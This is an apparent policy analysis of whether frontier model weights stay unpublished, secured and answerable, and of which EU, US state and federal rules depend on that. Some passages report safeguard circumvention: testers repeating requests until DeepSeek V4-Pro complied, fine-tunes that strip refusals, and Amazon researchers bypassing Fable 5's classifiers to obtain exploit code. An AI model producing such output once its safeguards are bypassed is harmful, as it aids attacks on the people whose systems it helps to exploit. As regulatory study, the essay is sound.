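# Do frontier AI model weights stay closed and under developer control? Testing a premise of AI regulation

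## What does it mean for a model to be closed and under its developer's control?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer obtains by training it on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Other developers keep a model closed-weight by sharing the weights only with the companies that host it for them and letting the public use it only through a website or a paid connection.

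The difference matters for regulation because many AI rules, including laws in the European Union and California, place duties on the developer of a powerful model. A developer can most easily prevent misuse or correct a dangerous fault when it holds the only copies. These duties rest on the premise that the weights of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) are unpublished, secured against theft, and held by a developer whom a regulator can reach.

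### The file and the service

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides a model's life into two phases. In training, specialised chips run code over a large amount of text and other data to produce the weights. In inference, when the model is used, chips combine the weights with a request to compute an answer. The weight files of frontier models are large but manageable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the file that Moonshot released on 27 July 2026 was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

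Customers of a closed-weight model never receive its weights. They type into a chat page or have a program send requests through an application programming interface (API). The service typically adds standing instructions, screens the request for harmful content, runs the model, screens the answer and keeps a record. Someone who holds the weights can skip the screening and record-keeping, write different instructions, retrain the model on any material and share copies.

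Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, even for someone who has the weights, so the risk of malicious retraining lies mostly with well-resourced groups. Using a model without retraining it is easier, because other companies will host it. On the day the K3 weights came out, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already offered K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

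### What control permits after release

A developer that is the only holder of a model's weights keeps several powers over the model after people start using it. Publishing the weights ends most of these powers, and the rest then apply only to the developer's own customers.

| Power | While the weights are closed | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Covers everyone who uses the service | Covers only the developer's own customers |
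| Check and ban users | A ban cuts off access | A banned user can run a copy or go to another host |
| Add filters | New filters apply to all users at once | Whoever runs a copy can switch them off |
| Fix faults | The developer replaces the model for everyone | The developer can offer a new version, but holders may keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The developer stops serving it | Existing copies go on working |

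Monitoring, filters and bans work only when users have to go through the developer to reach the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes this point and adds that the refusals a developer trains into a model remain after the weights are published, though often not for long. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Retraining removes refusals more thoroughly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

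A developer can withdraw a faulty closed model, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies on other people's machines. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open weights, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse but a poor one against a motivated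 person, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

Control of the weights does not make a model safe. Users can trick closed-weight models into harmful answers too, and Tse and colleagues concede that a provider has only a narrow view of what customers do with the output. Publishing the weights also has benefits. AISI's list includes private hosting, which sends no data back to the developer, and a model that no provider can change or retire under its users. However, a developer that keeps its weights closed can respond to a danger it discovers late. It can also publish the weights later, but it cannot undo publication.

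### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into seven levels. The first four count as closed: models that outsiders cannot use at all; models inside a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7; models available through an API; and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. The other three are increasingly open: models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1; releases that add the training data and code under some restrictions; and releases of all this without restrictions.

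A single scale leaves out who gets access. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) prefer to ask which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which groups get it. In staged access, the developer changes these groups over time. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were to have it at first, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

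Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but members of a private online forum were using it on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. This was unauthorised use of a service, and the report doesn't mention any copying of weights. The company can lock out such users once it finds them, because they depend on machines that somebody else runs, but it couldn't lock out someone running their own copy of the weights.

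Licences put conditions on weights that are already public. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for its Llama models, and forbids certain uses. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, any business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Such terms give a developer legal leverage over large, identifiable firms with something to lose in court. But they don't technically prevent anyone from running the model, so weights under a restrictive licence still count as published.

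To make a model fully open source, a developer must release the weights along with other essentials such as the code and documentation, and let anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree about exactly which components this covers. Most models that the press calls open source don't meet this standard. For control after release, however, the weights matter more than the other components. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore identifies the critical point as when the public can download the weights. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

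Closed weights can also be stored outside the developer's own facilities. A few companies own most of the hardware that can run frontier models, and many developers rent from them. Nobel and colleagues cite press reports of a deal in which OpenAI would use Google's cloud, with a third company, CoreWeave, supplying some of the capacity. A developer has to load the weights onto rented machines to serve a model from them. "Under the developer's control" therefore often means control by contract, and the security of the weights depends on the host's staff and systems.

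### The premise in three parts

The premise bundles three conditions, and each can fail while the other two hold.

*Unpublished* means that the developer has not released the weights for download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fails only this condition. Nobody stole the weights, and American authorities can question, sue or fine OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, but none of those measures would recover the copies people have already downloaded.

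*Secured* means that nobody has stolen or leaked the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose an engineer at a closed developer copies the weights and sells them. The developer still hasn't published the weights and still answers to its regulator. It can ban users and add filters on its own service, but these measures don't affect the copy held by the buyer, whom the developer may not know about.

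*Answerable* means that a regulator can reach whoever holds the weights. For eleven days in July 2026, this was nearly the only condition in doubt for Kimi K3. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, offered the model as a service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. In between, the weights were unpublished and, as far as anyone has reported, secure. A Western government could perhaps have blocked the service at home, but it would have had much more trouble making Moonshot change the model or hand over test results. Chinese authorities would have had no such difficulty, so whether a developer is answerable depends on the regulator.

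Publishing a model's weights also makes this last condition somewhat harder to meet. The founder of the web-publishing project Drupal argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that open weights divide control among the organisation that trains a model, the site that distributes it, the team that fine-tunes it and the business that builds a product on it. Each can answer for its own decisions, and the essay, which favours open weights, argues that the law should hold each responsible for them. A rule that applies only to the developer does not cover the other three.

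### The best models, or the dangerous ones?

People who say that frontier AI is closed may mean either of two things. The first is that the best models are closed, which is a relative claim because it compares open-weight models with the best models available on the same date. The second is that all models above some dangerous-capability threshold are closed. Such a threshold is a fixed level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons biology, above which a developer or government calls for special safeguards. This second claim is absolute because it does not depend on how capable the best models are.

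Hacking tests from 2026 show how the two can differ. One of AISI's exercises, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Suppose a government had set its threshold at completing this attack without human help.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-weight** | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex come out | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 bring a large jump in ability | Still ahead | Still ahead; the strongest complete the attack in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |
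| **Open-weight** | Behind | Behind | GLM-5.2 equals February's closed models on short tasks but stalls in the attack | Kimi K3 completes the attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

The relative claim is true in every column. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that in July the leading American models got to step 28.5 of the attack on average and Kimi K3 to step 17. The absolute claim stopped being true on 27 July, when a model that can complete the attack became available for download. Closed models had improved in the meantime, but that did not reduce what open-weight models could do. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. For dangerous abilities, AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before the ability is available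 without the developer's safeguards.

How firmly we can say that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If the government in this example had required success in half of all attempts, the absolute claim would still have been true after Kimi K3's release. The exercise is also easier than a real attack because the simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalize an intruder for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

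The relative claim can also fail first, if an open-weight model takes the lead before any model is dangerous. A better closed model the next month would restore it. The absolute claim can't be restored this way, because copies of a dangerous model's weights would stay in circulation whatever closed developers did next. A government could only set a new, higher threshold.

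## Which AI rules depend on the premise?

Almost no AI rules require developers to keep frontier weights private, but legislators have mostly assumed that they will. Developers can meet a duty to test a model before release even if they then publish the weights, because they do the testing while they are still the only holders. Once the weights are out, they mostly can't meet a duty to keep the model safe in use or take it off the market. A few rules also include a check on whether the premise still holds, usually by comparing a closed model with the best one that anyone can download.

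### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and reserves the heaviest duties for those "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. This kind of limit is called a compute threshold.

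Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much computation went into it, so the presumption works for open-weight and closed-weight models alike. The presumption still needs a developer who can be held accountable, because outsiders can only estimate the amount of computation. The Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission and lets it argue that its model doesn't belong in the class despite passing the threshold.

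The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the FLOP threshold is fixed. As models improve, it will therefore cover more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, drafted its safety chapter for perhaps 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that a threshold that covered only a handful of models when the Act passed might soon be out of date. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

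Providers of models in this class have four further duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Publishing the weights does not affect the testing duty, but it leaves much less to protect through cybersecurity. The provider can still partly meet the duties to reduce risks and report incidents. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, though users may remove the refusals, and it can report incidents it hears about from its own customers or the news.

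A developer can't avoid these duties by publishing its weights. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model is dangerous, to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from the first two requirements. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes clear that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Many other open-weight models wouldn't qualify either, because the licence has to let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that make large users ask for separate permission. Llama and Kimi K3 would probably fail because their terms place limits on big companies.

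Article 93 depends on the premise more than any other part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme measure available. The Commission can instead ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and its AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider before making any request.

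The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can recall a closed-weight model by no longer serving it, but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

A provider that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine works only if the EU can hold the provider to account, so the Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. This includes open-source developers if their models carry systemic risk. The Act has less control over people who alter a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computation, and removing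 a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them at first. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

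This duty depends on the premise because it covers only "unreleased" weights, so it no longer applies to weights a developer has published. The law doesn't restrict publication. It counts making a model available for others to copy and modify as deployment, so a developer that does this must publish a report on the model, just as it would when launching a paid service. California gets information about an open-weight model when it comes out, but has little power over it afterwards. Even for closed models, the law has no counterpart to Article 93.

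SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer has no duty under that clause to tell the state about a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether frontier weights are still secured.

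SB 53 also takes some account of what is already public. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the danger from information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. If Kimi K3 would give out the same dangerous instructions as a closed model, the closed model's developer could not use that as an excuse. The California duty to assess such risks therefore stays in place when an open-weight model catches up with closed ones.

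New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments, which align the act with California's law, on 27 March 2026. The original act applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version adopts California's definition of covered models.

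New York's requirements are similar to California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists disclosures to the state, published risk management documents and safety incident reports, with the strictest requirements applying only to large developers. Under the agreement Hochul announced in December 2025, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

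New York differs more in its regulator. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will make rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad, so it could presumably adjust some requirements without waiting for the legislature if changes in the availability of weights made them useless. But it would still struggle to enforce rules against a developer that does no business in New York, and it could not enforce them against anonymous people with copies of a model.

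### The federal review of frontier models

After an executive order of 2 June 2026, federal officials drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. They finished it about two months later, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to a leak, the framework does not cover open-weight models. The article suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the commotion over Chinese ones.

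A voluntary review requires a cooperative developer, but if it takes place before release, it doesn't require the weights to stay unpublished afterwards. A review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still correct faults found later. The government has reportedly left open-weight models out of the review, although for those models it would be the last opportunity to act.

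The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* responds to a common argument for the exemption, that reviewing a model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. It says people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. It adds that easy removal is a bad reason to leave safeguards out in the first place.

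The piece then raises the harder problem that a mandatory review would have little force unless the government could ban a model that failed. Many people think a ban on open weights is impossible. The author quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects published weights to spread around the world within minutes and an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers in the US. Peng's argument is strong for weights that are already public, especially foreign ones, but weaker for an American developer that has not yet published, because the government knows who holds the only copies and can ask that developer to wait. Since the present framework is voluntary and secret, outsiders can't tell what officials would do about a model that performed badly.

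### What developers promise

Leading developers have also written rules for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the developer to test whether a model is approaching them. It also commits the developer to secure the weights against more sophisticated thieves and add safeguards against misuse by customers as a model becomes more dangerous.

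These promises fit a developer that keeps its weights closed, but they mean little for a model whose weights it has published. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, addressed this in its Frontier AI Framework by making the release decision a safeguard. It promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome until other measures had reduced the risk.

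Anthropic and OpenAI also planned for the premise failing at another company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from spring 2025, with the EU Code. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous-capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed.

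OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Both companies' clauses are broad enough to cover an open-weight release. If a Chinese or American developer published a dangerous model, Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore use its clause to weaken the protections around its own closed models.

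A company can revise such a policy at any time. SB 53 gives the promises some legal force by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But a developer that wants to do less can legally publish a weaker framework and follow that instead.

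### The exemption in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice makes a comparison with published models part of a public rule. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. In the sixth commitment of that chapter, developers who sign the Code promise adequate cybersecurity against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of their models. They must keep up this protection for a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". (Parameters here are the weights.)

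A model can also lose the protection while it stays closed. The security commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download, no matter who published the downloadable model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 from Beijing in July 2026, it may therefore have ended the commitment for every weaker model that a signatory was still guarding.

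The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, so a developer can better spend its security budget on newer models. This holds for an old model that has fallen behind in every respect. But a model might be worse than Kimi K3 at writing software and better at biology, and it is unclear from the Code's wording whether such a model counts as inferior. It would be safer to require that the published model be at least as capable in every area that could cause serious harm. Otherwise, a developer could stop securing a model with a dangerous ability that no published model yet matches.

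A developer that relies on the exemption takes some legal risk. Article 55, which is binding, requires adequate cybersecurity and makes no exception for models that have fallen behind, so a signatory is trusting that the Commission will accept the Code's standard of adequacy. The exemption also gives no one a new duty to deal with the published model that triggered it. If Kimi K3 were dangerous enough to need protection from thieves, the Code would only relieve the developers of weaker models of a pointless duty.

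### The AI Diffusion rule

US export controls briefly included a similar test. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion rule. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled exports, under the code 4E091. The official summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the department's export-control office, limits this control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for a group of close allies. For most other destinations, officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

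According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials didn't believe that any existing model met this test when they wrote it. The entry exempted published weights, as well as closed weights if the model was trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the number used to train the largest published model, whichever was higher. The National Law Review describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" as developers published more advanced models.

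Suppose a closed model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the best open-weight model used 3 × 10^26, the threshold rises to that figure and the developer can export the closed model freely, even if it is the better of the two. If an open-weight model instead matches the closed model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the closed model stays under export control, although people everywhere can download an equally capable one. Counting operations is easier than measuring capabilities, but it misses improvements in efficiency. The EU Code's comparison of capabilities would treat both cases more sensibly, if regulators could agree on how to measure them.

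Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the comparison slightly differently, as the minimum number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model's performance. Under that description, a developer could not raise the threshold by using more operations than necessary to train an open-weight model.

The rule also applied to closed models that companies made by retraining open-weight ones, but only if the retraining was large. Perkins Coie and the National Law Review put the threshold at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a training total, whichever was higher, whereas WilmerHale gives 10^25 and 10%. The larger figures are more likely to be right, because the limit on fine-tuning elsewhere in the rule is 25%.

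AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, reproduces the rule's guidelines for foreign data centres, which contain that other limit. A data centre that wanted standing permission to import American chips would have had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. Where an outsider might extract the weights in six months or less, it could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed channel. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American equipment, so the US claimed authority over some foreign developers. The rule thus tried to keep weights secure and their holders accountable. But the guidelines exempted "intentional publication of model weights", so a developer that could not get a licence to send its model to one customer in China could still have published it for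 everyone.

Sources disagree about whether the government repealed the Diffusion rule or only stopped enforcing it, largely because they describe different dates. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but it didn't complete the legal steps. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department submitted a new rule for White House review that would have undone parts of the Diffusion rule, then withdrew it in March. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, found that the Diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" although the department acted as if it had been repealed.

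The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a few chip provisions survive but that the entry for model weights, 4E091, does not.

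American export controls now have no entry for model weights, closed or open. The November rule focuses on computing power instead. For example, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Such a control can still slow the training of new models and the large-scale use of existing ones after their weights become public. It does not depend on weights staying closed and under developer control, though it does depend on the chips' owners being answerable.

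### Monitoring in place of restriction

An earlier American report proposed monitoring whether the premise holds, without imposing any duty that depends on it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. The Decoder's *US government opts against regulating open source AI models for now* summarises the definition NTIA used as a model with at least 10 billion parameters that suits a wide range of uses and could pose serious risks to public safety, for instance by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

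NTIA published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. It said that open weights weaken a few large developers' hold on the market and let people use models without sharing their data, but could also harm national security, safety and privacy. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and act if the evidence changed.

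NTIA proposed to do this with "leading indicators", measures that would give warning before a dangerous open-weight model arrived. One candidate was the ability of the best closed models, because NTIA expected open models to do similar things "within months or years". If government testers found that a new closed model could carry out a serious cyberattack, the lag would give officials time to have vulnerable systems repaired or to consider limits on publishing model weights.

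This approach can still work if developers publish frontier models, provided they do so late enough. It fails if the best model is open-weight from its first day, because there is then no closed predecessor to test. The government also needs access to closed models, so their developers have to be answerable to it or at least cooperative. NTIA set no threshold for moving from monitoring to restriction, so an indicator could give a clear warning without obliging anyone to act. NTIA did recognise that the definition it had to use, with its minimum of 10 billion parameters, will leave out models that deserve attention if developers keep getting advanced abilities out of smaller models.

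President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the NTIA report never had the force of law. AISI and CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models is still the sort of evidence NTIA recommended collecting, but no American rule specifies what should happen as a result.

### Rule by rule

In the table, a rule "needs" a part of the premise if its lever would fail, wholly or largely, without it.

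| Rule | Lever | Part of the premise it needs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Answerable throughout; unpublished for cybersecurity | Enforceable for new models; for existing ones from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(2) | Lighter paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk | None | In force |
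| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Unpublished, secured and answerable | Enforceable for new models; for existing ones from 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, sixth commitment | Protection of weights, unless a more capable model is downloadable | Unpublished, for the model itself and for any better one | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, protection of unreleased weights, incident reports | Answerable throughout; unpublished for the protection of weights | In force |
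| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework, disclosures, incident reports | Answerable | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal frontier review | Voluntary government review | Answerable or cooperative developer; reportedly excludes open-weight models | Final, but the text is secret |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks | Protection of weights and limits on misuse, both stricter for more dangerous models | Unpublished and secured; may loosen if another developer releases a dangerous model | Voluntary; the companies can revise them |
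| AI Diffusion rule | Export licences for the most advanced closed weights | Unpublished, secured and answerable | Never enforced; rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
| NTIA report | Monitoring, with restriction as a later option | Unpublished for long enough to give warning | Advice only; Trump revoked the order behind it |

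## What can a government do with a closed model that it cannot do with an open one?

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn. The United States has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Four days later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, after which no government could have withdrawn it in the same way.

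### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like harmful hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

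Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models were a concern.

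Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign person's access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The reason Lutnick gave in the letter was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, the administration's side emphasized Amazon's finding more. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had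 been jailbroken* (2026) mentions a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the bypass narrow and the flaws it had seen minor and already known. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if governments recalled them over such findings. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

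Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

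The government first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions at any time.

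Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Because CAISI's verdict covered the old safeguards too, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the outcome.

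Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the final letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

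### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers, but had never issued one as broad as this.

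Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce Department regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. This second ground fits the order poorly because those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order also shut out Canadians and Britons.

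More basically, Anthropic may not have exported anything. Under the regulations, a company exports controlled technology when it sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count, but a customer only sends a request and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

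The Bureau of Industry and Security had taken a similar view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that letting someone use software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

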